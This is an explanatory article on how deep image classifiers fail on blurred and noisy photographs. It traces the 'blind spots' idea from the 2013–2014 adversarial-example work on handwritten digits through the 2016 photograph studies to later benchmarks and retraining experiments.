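# Blurred and Noisy Images as Blind Spots of Deep Networks

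## Blur, noise and deliberate attacks: the basic concepts

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "cat" or "stop sign", from a fixed list. Since 2012 the best classifiers have mostly been deep neural networks. Such a network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers by working through a large collection of labelled pictures. The networks make few mistakes on clear pictures like those in the collection, but they can make many more on pictures that are slightly out of focus or grainy, even though people have no trouble with those pictures. The phrase "blind spots" was first used for weaknesses of networks in 2013, when it referred to pictures that researchers had deliberately altered, by calculation, to make a network err. That problem is easily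 confused with the mistakes networks make on blurred or grainy pictures.

### Pictures as points in a space

A black-and-white digital picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is a number for brightness, usually from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Many papers rescale this range to run from 0 to 1. Reading the grid row by row turns it into a list of numbers. The handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard practice set, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each digit is a list of 784 numbers. Colour takes three numbers per pixel, so each 32-by-32 photograph in CIFAR-10, another practice set, is a list of 3,072 numbers. Pictures from ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes, usually take more than a hundred thousand numbers each.

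Two numbers fix a point on a map, three fix a point in a room, and 784 fix a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Distance in that space works much as it does on a map. The L2 distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels.

A classifier labels every point in this space, including the vast majority that would look like static on a screen. It therefore divides the space into regions, one or more for each class, and the surface where the label changes is the decision boundary. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) call the set of points that the classifier gets wrong its error set. Static has no correct label, so they consider only real pictures and altered versions of them, and they assume that the alteration doesn't change the correct label.

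Accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly. Most networks produce a probability for each class. Top-1 accuracy counts an answer as correct only if the most probable class is the right one, while top-5 accuracy accepts any answer where the right class is among the five most probable. Dodge and Karam (2016) explain in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* that the looser measure is used because a photograph often shows several objects and its label names only the dominant one.

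### Noise and blur on five pixels

Take a single row of five pixels that crosses a thin bright line on a dark background: 40, 40, 200, 40, 40.

Additive Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to every pixel. The numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation, σ (sigma), sets the curve's width, and about two thirds of the numbers fall within σ of zero. With σ = 10, five pixels might change by +6, −12, +3, −9 and +14. Salt-and-pepper noise turns a few random pixels fully white or fully black and leaves the rest unchanged.

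Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, with weights that shrink along a bell curve as the neighbours get further away. A short version uses the weights ¼, ½ and ¼. The middle pixel becomes ¼ × 40 + ½ × 200 + ¼ × 40 = 120, and the pixel to its left becomes ¼ × 40 + ½ × 40 + ¼ × 200 = 80. (At the two ends, the edge value stands in for the missing neighbour.)

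| Version of the row | Pixel values | L2 distance from the clean row |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40, 40, 200, 40, 40 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 10 | 46, 28, 203, 31, 54 | 21.6 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 40, 255, 200, 40, 0 | 218.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 40, 80, 120, 80, 40 | 98.0 |

The blurred line is still there, but it is now 40 levels above its neighbours instead of 160. Blur is a low-pass filter, which means it removes fine detail and keeps coarse structure. It is also deterministic, so applying the same blur to two copies of a picture gives identical results, whereas noise differs each time.

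Papers use σ for the strength of both blur and noise, which can mislead because σ is an amount of brightness for noise and a width in pixels for blur. Dodge and Karam, for instance, varied σ from 10 to 100 brightness levels for noise and from 1 to 9 pixels for blur. L2 distances can also mislead, because they grow with the size of the picture even when each pixel changes by the same amount. One remedy is to divide by the square root of the number of pixels. The noisy row then has a distortion of 9.7 per pixel, close to the σ that produced it.

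Blur and noise both imitate things that happen to cameras. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, link Gaussian noise to low light and a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise to bit errors. They also distinguish the blur of a badly focused lens from that of a fast-moving camera. They call these changes corruptions and give each one a severity from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). A corruption changes how a picture looks but not what it shows. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) adds that corruptions are not crafted to fool a network.

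### Changes made against a particular model

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered after searching for a small change that makes a particular model err. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) framed this search as an optimisation problem. They chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest change, measured by L2 distance, that would make the network give that label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it.

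A toy classifier shows why it matters whether a change to an image was chosen using knowledge of the model. The classifier adds the third and fourth of the five pixels, subtracts the first, second and fifth, and answers "line" if the total is 100 or more. The clean row scores 120 and the noisy row in the table scores 106, so the answer is "line" for both. An attacker who knows the rule can change every pixel of the clean row by 10 in the direction that lowers the total. The row becomes 50, 50, 190, 30, 50, the score drops to 70, and the classifier no longer answers "line". The attacker moved the row by 22.4 in L2 distance, hardly further than the noise did. The noise lowered the score by only 14 because its effects on the total partly cancelled out, while each of the attacker's changes lowered it.

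The gap widens with the size of the picture. In a 784-pixel version of the same rule, the attacker shifts the total by 7,840, while random noise with σ = 10 typically shifts it by about 280. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that many tiny changes, all aligned with a model's weights, add up in this way to a large change in its output. Real networks don't apply one linear rule, but they argued that networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur.

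The blurred row scores only 40, so the toy classifier misclassifies it too, even though the blur was chosen without looking at the classifier's rule. The blur moved the row a long way, in a direction that happened to cause an error.

Corruptions and attacks differ in how the change to the image is chosen. A corruption comes from a lens, a sensor, the weather or a researcher imitating them, and does not depend on which model will process the image. An attacker uses a model to choose the change. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the model, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most submit images and see the model's answers. A black-box attacker may still develop the attack on a different model, since an adversarial example built against one network often works on another.

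Deliberate attacks and corruptions also differ in size. In a well-known demonstration on a photograph, Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The mildest noise that Dodge and Karam used had a standard deviation of ten such steps. Attackers have a reason to keep their changes small, since a large enough change could turn the picture into one of something else, and the network's new answer would then not be a mistake. Corruptions can be large and obvious as long as people still recognise the content. The two kinds of change also look different. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) contrasts the noise-like, meaningless texture of most adversarial changes with the patterns that fog or blur lays over a whole picture.

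Finally, researchers measure different things for corruptions and attacks. For a corruption, Ford and colleagues measure the probability that a randomly corrupted picture lands outside the error set. For attacks, they measure the probability that a clean picture lies further than some small distance ε from the nearest point of the error set. The first measure depends on what share of the corrupted pictures are errors, and the second on how close the nearest error is, so they are usually called "average case" and "worst case". The label "worst case" is slightly overstated, because the attacker looks for the worst change to each picture but the final score is still an average over pictures. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that you can't learn anything from a robust accuracy of 90% about the pictures that are easiest to attack.

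A guarantee against attacks doesn't automatically cover bad weather. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that such guarantees can rest on assumptions about the attacker that natural changes in the data do not satisfy. In the five-pixel example, a guarantee for every change up to an L2 distance of 25 would cover the noise and the attack but not the blur.

### Pictures unlike the training data

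Blur and noise are also forms of distribution shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) uses this term for any difference between the pictures or other data on which a model was trained and those on which it has to perform. Its examples include a tumour detector trained on data from a few hospitals and used in another, and a wildlife classifier applied to pictures from new cameras. A picture unlike anything in the training data is called out of distribution.

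Covariate shift is a special case in which the pictures change but the right label for any given picture does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes this as a change in p(x), the probability of meeting picture x, while p(y|x), the probability of label y given that picture, stays fixed. The true boundary between the classes does not move, but the examples may lie closer to it. Blur and noise fit this case as long as a blurred cat is still recognisably a cat. Once they are too strong for that, a wrong answer is no evidence against the model. Finding that strength requires showing the pictures to people.

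The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example from a 2025 experiment by Borszukovszki and colleagues, who showed Claude, a model that answers questions about pictures, a photograph of the Togetsukyo Bridge in Kyoto at increasing levels of defocus blur and asked where it was taken. Claude named the bridge when the photograph was sharp. At severities 2 and 3 it answered only "Kyoto, Japan", and at severity 4 it placed the scene at Lake Como in Italy. Its reported confidence did not indicate whether the answer was right.

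An obvious response is to train on such pictures. Data augmentation means adding altered copies of the training pictures, with their labels unchanged. Ford and colleagues did this with noise, drawing the strength σ for each copy at random between zero and a set limit. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels, and it has to keep producing new ones because the model changes as it learns and old attacks become less effective. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that ordinary augmentation uses changes that should turn up in practice, such as a shifted object, while adversarial training uses pictures that would hardly ever occur naturally but expose flaws in the model.

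Augmentation complicates testing. If a network has trained on the same blur that the test applies, blurred images are no longer a shift for it, and a good score is little evidence of how it would handle other defects. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the corruptions in their test and ask anyone who does so to state it.

### Two meanings of "blind spot"

When Szegedy and colleagues wrote of blind spots in 2013, they meant pockets of error very close to a correctly classified picture. Random sampling around the picture rarely hits one, but a search finds one near almost every picture. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first assumed that the pockets were tiny and tried to move adversarial examples out of them by adding noise or blur. That worked only in part, and they concluded that the pockets were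 "relatively large" in volume. The distance from the clean picture to the nearest pocket is still reliably small, as is the chance of landing in one by accident.

The phrase also fits ordinary kinds of pictures on which a model does badly, such as blurred photographs. This sort of weakness can be found without a search, because running a few hundred blurred photographs through the network reveals many errors. Dodge and Karam showed this in 2016, though they didn't use the phrase. The usual test on clean pictures misses both problems because its images almost never fall in a pocket and few of them are blurred.

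Some cases fall in between. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) uses "blind spot" for valid pictures from regions that the training data cover only thinly. For handwritten digits, rescaling and shifting the pixel values was enough to produce such pictures. They are still recognisable, but according to the paper, networks with adversarial training are easy to attack on them.

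The digit experiments of 2013 and 2014 concern pockets. The photograph tests of 2016 and the ImageNet-C benchmark concern whole kinds of picture. So do the comparisons with human viewers, the studies of real photographs and of models trained on web-scale data, and the failures on roads and in clinics. The geometry of errors under noise connects the two, since the same error set produces both. Experiments on image frequencies, which test how much a network relies on fine detail and how much on coarse structure, mostly concern whole kinds of picture but are also relevant to pockets.

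## Handwritten digits, 2013 and 2014: where the phrase "blind spots" came from

Szegedy and colleagues wrote in 2013 that deep networks have "intrinsic blind spots", and they used the phrase again as the heading of their paper's fourth section. That section starts from the smoothness assumption, which is that a picture within some small distance of a training picture should get the same label. The assumption sounds safe, since a change too small to see doesn't turn a 4 into a 9. Researchers took it for granted, and hoped that a deep network could also label pictures far from anything in its training data, such as a familiar object from a new angle.

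### Searching for pockets

To test the assumption, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change r that makes a network give a picture x some wrong label l. Their approximate method minimises this sum:

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is high when the network gives label l a low probability, and the constant c sets how heavily the objective penalizes changes to the picture. When c is large, the best solution barely changes the picture, and the network still labels it correctly. Lowering c allows the larger changes needed to produce l. They searched over c for a small change that still produced l.

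The search worked on every picture the researchers tried, both digits and photographs. They described the results as "pockets" that random sampling around a picture would rarely hit. As a possible explanation, they suggested that the pockets resemble the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line although there is one arbitrarily close to every point. They said they didn't know how often such pictures occur.

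*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to estimate how often random versions of a digit get a wrong label. Plain sampling is impractical for very rare errors, because even five billion random versions will probably miss an error that occurs once in a trillion. The method draws thousands of random versions, keeps the tenth that came closest to a wrong label, and varies those at random without letting any fall short of the cutoff for that tenth. It then repeats the process. If six rounds each keep a tenth before the errors appear, the estimated probability of an error is one in a million.

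They applied the method to 50 test digits and an ordinary digit network, and treated any probability below about 1 in 10^108 as zero. When each pixel could change by at most 0.1, they judged the network "already predominantly robust". Random changes within that limit have a standard deviation of about 0.058, which is close to the size of the attacks from 2013. The claim that random sampling rarely finds the pockets is therefore well supported, at least for changes as small as the attacks.

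### Attacks and noise on the same digits

The 2013 paper compared attacks to Gaussian noise on MNIST. It measured both as distortion per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, so a distortion of 0.06 is about 15 of the usual 255 brightness levels. Two of the networks had two intermediate layers each, with 100 units per layer in one network and 200 in the other. Neither network made any mistakes on the clean digits in the table, but those digits came from the training set.

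| Change to the digits | Distortion per pixel | Error of the 100-unit network | Error of the 200-unit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the 100-unit network | 0.058 | 100% | 6.6% |
| Attack on the 200-unit network | 0.065 | 20.3% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 5% | 4.3% |

Noise about five times as large as the attack caused roughly a twentieth as many errors. Noise had a similarly small effect in a further experiment on digits from outside the training set, where noise of 0.1 raised the error of three networks from about 2% to between 2.6% and 2.8%.

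Szegedy and colleagues also showed a panel of digits under noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. The caption calls these digits "hardly readable" and gives an accuracy of 51%, where guessing would get about 10%. The caption doesn't name the network, and the paper reports no test of how well people read the same digits.

The paper used noise only for comparison with its attacks and tested no blur, but such results made networks look robust to noise. The noise was plainly visible and much larger than the attack, yet mostly harmless. In the most extreme case, a network still got half the digits right when people could barely make them out. The comparison shows that size alone doesn't make a change dangerous. As in the five-pixel example, the effects of random noise largely cancel, so noise must be larger than an attack to have the same effect.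 A later section works out how much larger.

A network that labels a noisy digit correctly may still be unable to tell a digit from pure noise. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit-recognition network 10,000 images of pure noise. It assigned a digit label with a probability above one half to more than 98% of them, and its average confidence in these mistakes was 92.8%.

Networks trained on different sets of images also shared blind spots. Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits into two halves, trained networks on each, and enlarged the attacks to a distortion of 0.1. Attacks made for a network trained on one half caused error rates of 22% to 50% on networks trained on the other half. Noise of the same size caused error rates below 3%.

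### Noise and blur as a remedy

Gu and Rigazio hoped that noise, which does so little harm, might even help by moving adversarial digits out of the small pockets of input space where networks misclassify them. They attacked four digit-recognition networks with a simplified version of the 2013 search, which raised error to at least 99.6% at average distortions of 0.084 to 0.098. Then they added noise or blur to the attacked digits and classified them again.

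The table gives their blur results for two of the networks. One is convolutional, which means it slides small filters across the picture, and the other is fully connected, which means every unit in a layer is linked to every unit in the next. The kernel size is the width in pixels of the window the blur averages over.

| Network | Digits | Error without blur | Error with kernel 5 | Error with kernel 11 |
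|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Clean | 0.9% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Convolutional | Attacked | 100% | 53.8% | 43.8% |
| Fully connected, 100 units | Clean | 1.8% | 2.6% | 11.3% |
| Fully connected, 100 units | Attacked | 99.9% | 43.5% | 62.8% |

The wider blur helped the convolutional network recover more of the attacked digits. The fully connected network recovered fewer, probably because an 11-pixel window covers more than a third of a digit's width and the blur itself did damage, raising the error on clean digits sixfold. Noise helped less. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the input and the intermediate layers let the convolutional network recover a little over 35% of the attacked digits. None of the methods tested in these experiments brought the error on attacked digits close to the error on clean ones.

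### Are the blind spots large?

Gu and Rigazio had some reason to conclude that the blind spots are relatively large. Noise of 0.1 is about as big as the attack that moved the digit into the blind spot. If the spot were narrower than that in most directions, the noise should have moved nearly every copy out of it.

But a recovery rate is a poor measure of the size of the misclassified region, because it also depends on how far past the decision boundary the attack went. If the boundary is flat and the attack stops just past it, random noise will carry the digit back across in about half of all draws, even if the region on the other side is vast. The blur results are weaker evidence still, because blur smooths away the fine-grained change that the attacker added rather than pushing the picture in a random direction. Gu and Rigazio came close to this point when they took the success of blur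 as a sign that adversarial changes consist mostly of fine detail.

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, ran a more direct test. They made 125 adversarial digits and classified 100 noisy copies of each one and of its original at each of many noise strengths. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the attack to move adversarial digits completely out of the wrong region, but the regions around the original digits were much more stable. Results varied a great deal between adversarial digits.

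Other evidence counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny, scattered pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit step by step in the direction of an attack and found that the wrong labels covered long unbroken stretches. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the adversarial digits shared by two fully connected networks span about 25 dimensions. This gives an attacker many directions to choose from, but they are few compared with the image's 784 dimensions, which fits with random noise so seldom producing adversarial examples.

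Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, give the best reason not to picture the blind spots as large in every direction. They imitated the effects of printing and scanning a digit. Cropping one pixel from the width and height and then resizing the image restored the right label for 78% of 10,000 adversarial digits, and a slight blur did so for 59%. Turning every pixel fully black or fully white restored 99% and barely reduced accuracy on clean digits. They concluded that for text, adversarial examples were an "academic curiosity". However, these attacks were not designed to survive the clean-up, and an attacker who knows about it can try to plan around it.

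So blind spots are "large" in the sense that they usually extend further than the attack that reached them, but an adversarial digit's wrong label is less stable than a clean digit's correct one.

### A denoiser in front of the network

For a stronger clean-up, Gu and Rigazio also trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes a picture into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it, to turn adversarial digits back into the originals. Passing the digits through this autoencoder first reduced the convolutional network's error on adversarial digits made to fool it from 100% to 2.6%. An autoencoder trained only on Gaussian noise of 0.1, with no adversarial examples, reduced the four networks' error to between 5% and 12%.

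Then they attacked the denoiser and classifier together as a single network. Fooling the convolutional network now took an average distortion of only 0.038, compared with 0.095 without the denoiser. The other three networks also became easier to attack. The researchers suggested that the denoiser may have added blind spots of its own because it was trained to rebuild pictures without any information about what the classifier needed from them.

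Later denoisers, mostly diffusion models (image generators that learn to remove noise step by step), work better but have not solved the problem. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) finds that a ready-made diffusion model can harm the classifier it feeds in ways that accuracy on clean pictures does not reveal, which is close to the explanation from 2014. Reported results have also fallen under new attacks. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), one such defence's accuracy under attack on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 fell from 70.64% to about 46% when it was re-evaluated. On ImageNet, *NADD* (2026) reports a record of 44.23%.

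Gu and Rigazio concluded that robustness has to be part of a network's training. Szegedy and colleagues had already calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition, could magnify a change in its input. The limits for its eight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is almost 800,000. High limits don't prove that attacks exist, but low ones would rule them out, so they proposed penalising high limits during training.

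The "deep contractive network" of 2014 applies a similar idea by penalizing how strongly each layer's output responds to small changes in its input. The gain was modest for the convolutional network, where the average distortion needed for an attack rose from 0.095 to 0.106. The error on clean digits also rose, from 0.9% to 1.2%, and the attacks still succeeded every time. For the 200-unit network, the penalty raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.102, and simply training with noise on all layers raised it to 0.099.

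### What digits could not show

Goodfellow and colleagues call MNIST digits "essentially binary", with each pixel recording ink or no ink. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that about 82% of the pixels are near 0 and 8% are near 1. Noise of 0.3 pushes only about 5% of these pixels past the midpoint between black and white. Even noise of 1 leaves roughly 70% on the correct side, so a digit that looks ruined still contains plenty of usable information.

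The choice of network may also have made the 2013 results look better, since none of the digit networks in the attack and noise experiments was convolutional. Zhang (2026), in *RECAP*, trained several networks on clean digits and tested them on 15 corruptions, including noise and blur. Corruption added about half as much error for a plain fully connected network as for the convolutional networks AlexNet and ResNet-18.

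Digit networks also have trouble with defects that the early papers did not test. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, reused the phrase "blind spots" for ordinary corruptions of digits. Their plain convolutional network got 99.2% of clean digits right, 98.3% under shot noise (the graininess of dim light), 93.7% under motion blur, and 56.3% when the digits were shifted within the frame. Under impulse noise, which resembles salt-and-pepper noise, the plain network got 95.2%, while three networks with adversarial training got 50% to 57%. Mu and Gilmer point to a shortcut that an earlier study had found in one such adversarially trained network, which cut off pixel values at about one half. This blocks small changes but not large ones.

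Blur can reduce accuracy far more than noise. The best of the many digit models compared in *LaF* (2022) got 96% right under the strongest Gaussian noise but only 18% under the strongest defocus blur, though people may also fail to read digits that blurred.

Measuring accuracy alone can also miss early damage from noise. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) scored the probabilities that a digit-recognition network gave to each label. Noise at 15% of each pixel's usual variation doubled their upper estimate of the error in those probabilities, though that estimate started very low.

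Noise reduced networks' accuracy much more on photographs, which have shading, texture and cluttered backgrounds, than on handwritten digits. Hendrycks and Dietterich later measured AlexNet's error at 43.5% on clean photographs and 88.6% on photographs with Gaussian noise, which was random rather than chosen by an attacker.

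## Photographs, 2016: failures on blur and noise without an attacker

Dodge and Karam thought an ordinary vision system was unlikely to come across adversarial examples and much more likely to receive pictures spoiled by a cheap sensor, a badly focused lens or heavy compression. Yet researchers usually trained and tested their networks on good photographs. Dodge and Karam wanted to find out how poor a picture had to be before accuracy suffered, and whether the network's design made a difference.

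### Four networks and five kinds of damage

Dodge and Karam tested four networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs. The Caffe Reference Model (a version of AlexNet) and VGG-CNN-S are fairly shallow, with five convolutional layers each. VGG-16 has 13, and GoogleNet has 21 more elaborate ones. For the test, they picked ten photographs at random from each of the 1,000 classes and damaged all 10,000 in five ways, applying one kind of damage at a time.

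| Damage | Range tested | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Standard deviation of 1 to 9 pixels | Steep losses even at moderate blur |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of 10 to 100 brightness levels | Below 20% on average at 90 |
| JPEG compression | Quality 20 down to 2 (100 is best) | Little loss until quality fell below 10 |
| JPEG2000 compression | Closeness to the original of 40 down to 20 decibels | Little loss until about 30 decibels |
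| Reduced contrast | Blends with plain grey, in steps of a tenth | Much smaller losses than under blur or noise |

The difference between noise and compression is partly due to the ranges tested. For JPEG2000, 30 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 8 brightness levels per pixel, and the worst setting to about 25, while the noise went up to 100. For changes of similar size, the networks weren't clearly better with compression than with noise. Still, they tolerated JPEG compression well, with accuracy barely changing between qualities of 100 and 20.

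Dodge and Karam published curves rather than tables. *DeepCorrect* (Borkar and Karam, 2017), a later paper from the same university, gives top-1 accuracy figures for AlexNet under blur and noise.

| Blur (pixels) | Accuracy | Noise (brightness levels) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | None | 56.9% |
| 1 | 44.6% | 10 | 52.2% |
| 2 | 29.3% | 20 | 37.4% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 40 | 12.6% |
| 4 | 7.9% | 60 | 4.4% |
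| 6 | 2.6% | 100 | 0.9% |

The best-known example from 2016 is a photograph of a Persian cat. VGG-16 recognised the cat when the photograph was sharp, but called it a toy poodle after a blur of 2 pixels, the same amount that halved AlexNet's accuracy. With noise instead of blur, it called the cat a chow-chow, another fluffy dog. (The caption gives the noise a variance of 50, which would make it milder than any noise in the main test. The 50 may actually be the standard deviation.) The network still identified the cat correctly under JPEG compression and low contrast.

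This much blur barely affects some current systems. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the vision-language model Qwen-7B got 97% of 100 pictures right both with and without a 2-pixel blur. The set contained only pictures that models had already answered correctly when sharp, which may favour simple ones. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues still found a loss of 9.4% for a classifier built on a large pre-trained image model under glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass.

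Dodge and Karam wrote in 2016 that people can still easily recognise pictures with noise of 90, but they did not test this on anyone, though later experiments did. They made no such claim about the strongest blur, 9 pixels, so some of the errors at that level may be on pictures that nobody could name. They also never combined two kinds of damage, although a photograph taken in dim light can easily be both grainy and blurred by camera shake.

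### Guesses about texture and depth

Dodge and Karam suggested that blur does so much harm because it removes texture, which the networks may use to tell classes apart. They did not test this idea, and a test came only with later work on image frequencies.

They also noticed that VGG-16 and GoogleNet lost accuracy more slowly under noise than the two shallower networks. They suggested that a deeper network may have more room to learn features that noise doesn't disturb. But four networks are too few to settle this, especially since they also differ in filter size and number of adjustable values, which ranges from 7 million to 138 million.

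In a much larger comparison, *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) ranked 1,174 trained models on clean photographs and on photographs with noise of roughly 51 to 112 brightness levels. Vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another, tended to rank higher on the noisy photographs than on the clean ones if they used larger patches or took in smaller pictures. Both choices affected the ranking more than model size did. Averaging is the likely reason, since the mean of a k-by-k-pixel patch has 1/k² of the noise variance of a single pixel.

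Rankings may understate the value of size, though. In one family of transformers with the same patch and image sizes, noise cut the smallest model's accuracy from 75.5% to 40.3%, but the largest model's only from 85.8% to 76.6%. A larger model can be wider as well as deeper, so this neither confirms nor rules out the guess about depth. The largest model also did better on these noisy photographs than AlexNet did on clean ones.

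Kim and colleagues' results do count against another remark from 2016, Dodge and Karam's description of max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small window, as a protection against noise. It protects poorly compared with averaging, because the largest of several noisy values tends to be one that the noise has pushed up. When Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs of aircraft, those with average pooling in the first stage got 43.1% right under noise, and those with max pooling got 27.3%. On photographs of birds, the two did almost equally well.

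### Training on blurred photographs

All four networks in the 2016 test were trained on good photographs, so the test couldn't show why they failed. Blur might remove the information needed to name the object, the networks' design might be unsuitable, or their training might have included too few blurred images. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) tried to separate these explanations in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*. They had reason to suspect the training images, because ImageNet's photographs come from photo-sharing sites, where people mostly upload their better shots.

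They simulated a badly focused lens by spreading each point of light into a disc, and motion by spreading it along a straight line. Before blurring the pictures, they resized each one so that its shorter side measured 384 pixels, which made a given blur equally severe for all of them. The table shows top-5 accuracy for VGG-16 without extra training.

| Blur | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.9% |
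| Horizontal motion, 8 pixels long | 83.3% |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.5% |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 4 | 62.4% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 8 | 17.4% |

A disc blur with a radius of 8 pixels has a standard deviation of 4 in each direction, the same as the milder Gaussian blur, and the two reduce accuracy by almost the same amount. For a network not trained on blurred images, the width of a blur therefore seems to matter more than its shape. When Vasiljevic and colleagues fed the pictures to the network at twice the size, accuracy on the strongest defocus fell from 61.0% to 22.5%, because enlarging a picture also enlarges its blur. Dodge and Karam gave blur in pixels without stating the size of the pictures, which makes their results harder to compare with others.

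Vasiljevic and colleagues then trained VGG-16 for three more passes through the training photographs, using a mix of sharp pictures and pictures with defocus blur of radii from 2 to 8. Accuracy on the strongest of these blurs rose from 61.0% to 87.0%, while accuracy on sharp pictures fell only from 90.9% to 90.6%. So the blurred pictures still contained most of the necessary information, and the existing design could use it. Dodge and Karam had proposed training on poor pictures but feared it might reduce accuracy on good ones, and this result eased that concern.

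The mix of training images mattered. A network trained further only on the strongest blur became much worse on sharp pictures. Networks retrained on defocus blur did worse than the original on motion blur. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, found a similar limit in a newer kind of network. Despite the title, they trained on ordinary blur and noise, not on attacks. Training on strong blur raised their transformer's top-1 accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9% to 75.3% but barely affected its accuracy on noisy ones. Training on noise barely affected its accuracy on blurred ones. Accuracy on clean photographs hardly changed in either case.

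Vasiljevic and colleagues also tested a network on a harder task, assigning a class to every pixel, and extra training recovered less of the lost performance. They scored the overlap between the network's regions and the true ones. The strongest defocus reduced the score from 70.0% to 23.1%, and extra training raised it only to 43.0%. They attribute this to smeared outlines, which a network needs to separate objects but can often do without when naming them.

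They found the way VGG-16 failed somewhat reassuring. On blurred pictures it spread its probabilities over many more classes, so a system could detect the uncertainty and request another photograph. But this was an average over all pictures, and it may not carry over to models that state their confidence in words. In its Kyoto bridge example, *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) reports that Claude stated 90% confidence in the correct answer and 75% in a wrong one, Lake Como.

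### How blur and noise spread through the layers

Dodge and Karam also examined the outputs of VGG-16's filters for the Persian cat image. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a map of how strongly it responds at each point of the picture, and the next layer's filters work on those maps. Blur changed the first layer's maps only slightly, but the last convolutional layer's maps were very different from those for the sharp image. They concluded that small early changes grow as they pass through the network. Noise was already visible in the first layer's maps, because many of that layer's filters respond to fine detail, which noise adds across the whole picture. The last convolutional layer's maps looked less noisy, but were also very different from those for the original image.

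This covered only one photograph and two of the 13 layers, and a changed map isn't necessarily the cause of a wrong answer. Borkar and Karam tested causes more directly, in AlexNet and in a smaller network for CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32 photographs in 100 classes. For each filter in turn, they ran damaged pictures through the network, replaced that filter's output with its output for the clean picture, and measured how much accuracy improved. Under blur, the filters that mattered most in AlexNet's first layer were mainly those that respond to edges. Under noise, they included many that respond to patches of colour.

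Working on one layer at a time, they next restored the most important three quarters of the filters in AlexNet and the most important half in the smaller network. Restoring an entire layer would bring back the clean answer at any depth, so only partial repairs are informative. Repairs worked best in AlexNet's second layer and the smaller network's first, and worked less well in deeper layers. This fits the 2016 explanation that the unrepaired filters in a late layer have larger errors and few layers remain to make up for them. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) reports the same pattern for noise in other networks, with the last layers changing most.

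Retraining reveals a difference between noise and blur. Borkar and Karam retrained the smaller network on a mix of clean and damaged pictures, then averaged its accuracy over all levels of damage, including none.

| Layers retrained | Average accuracy with noise | Average accuracy with blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 25.0% |
| First layer only | 54.9% | 33.8% |
| All nine convolutional layers | 64.5% | 57.3% |

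New first-layer filters achieved about 70% of the possible gain for noise, but only about a quarter for blur. This agrees with the maps Dodge and Karam examined, where noise was obvious in the first layer and the effect of blur appeared mostly later. Early repair is still possible for blur, however. When Borkar and Karam added a small stack of new layers right after the first one, average accuracy with blur reached 49.2%.

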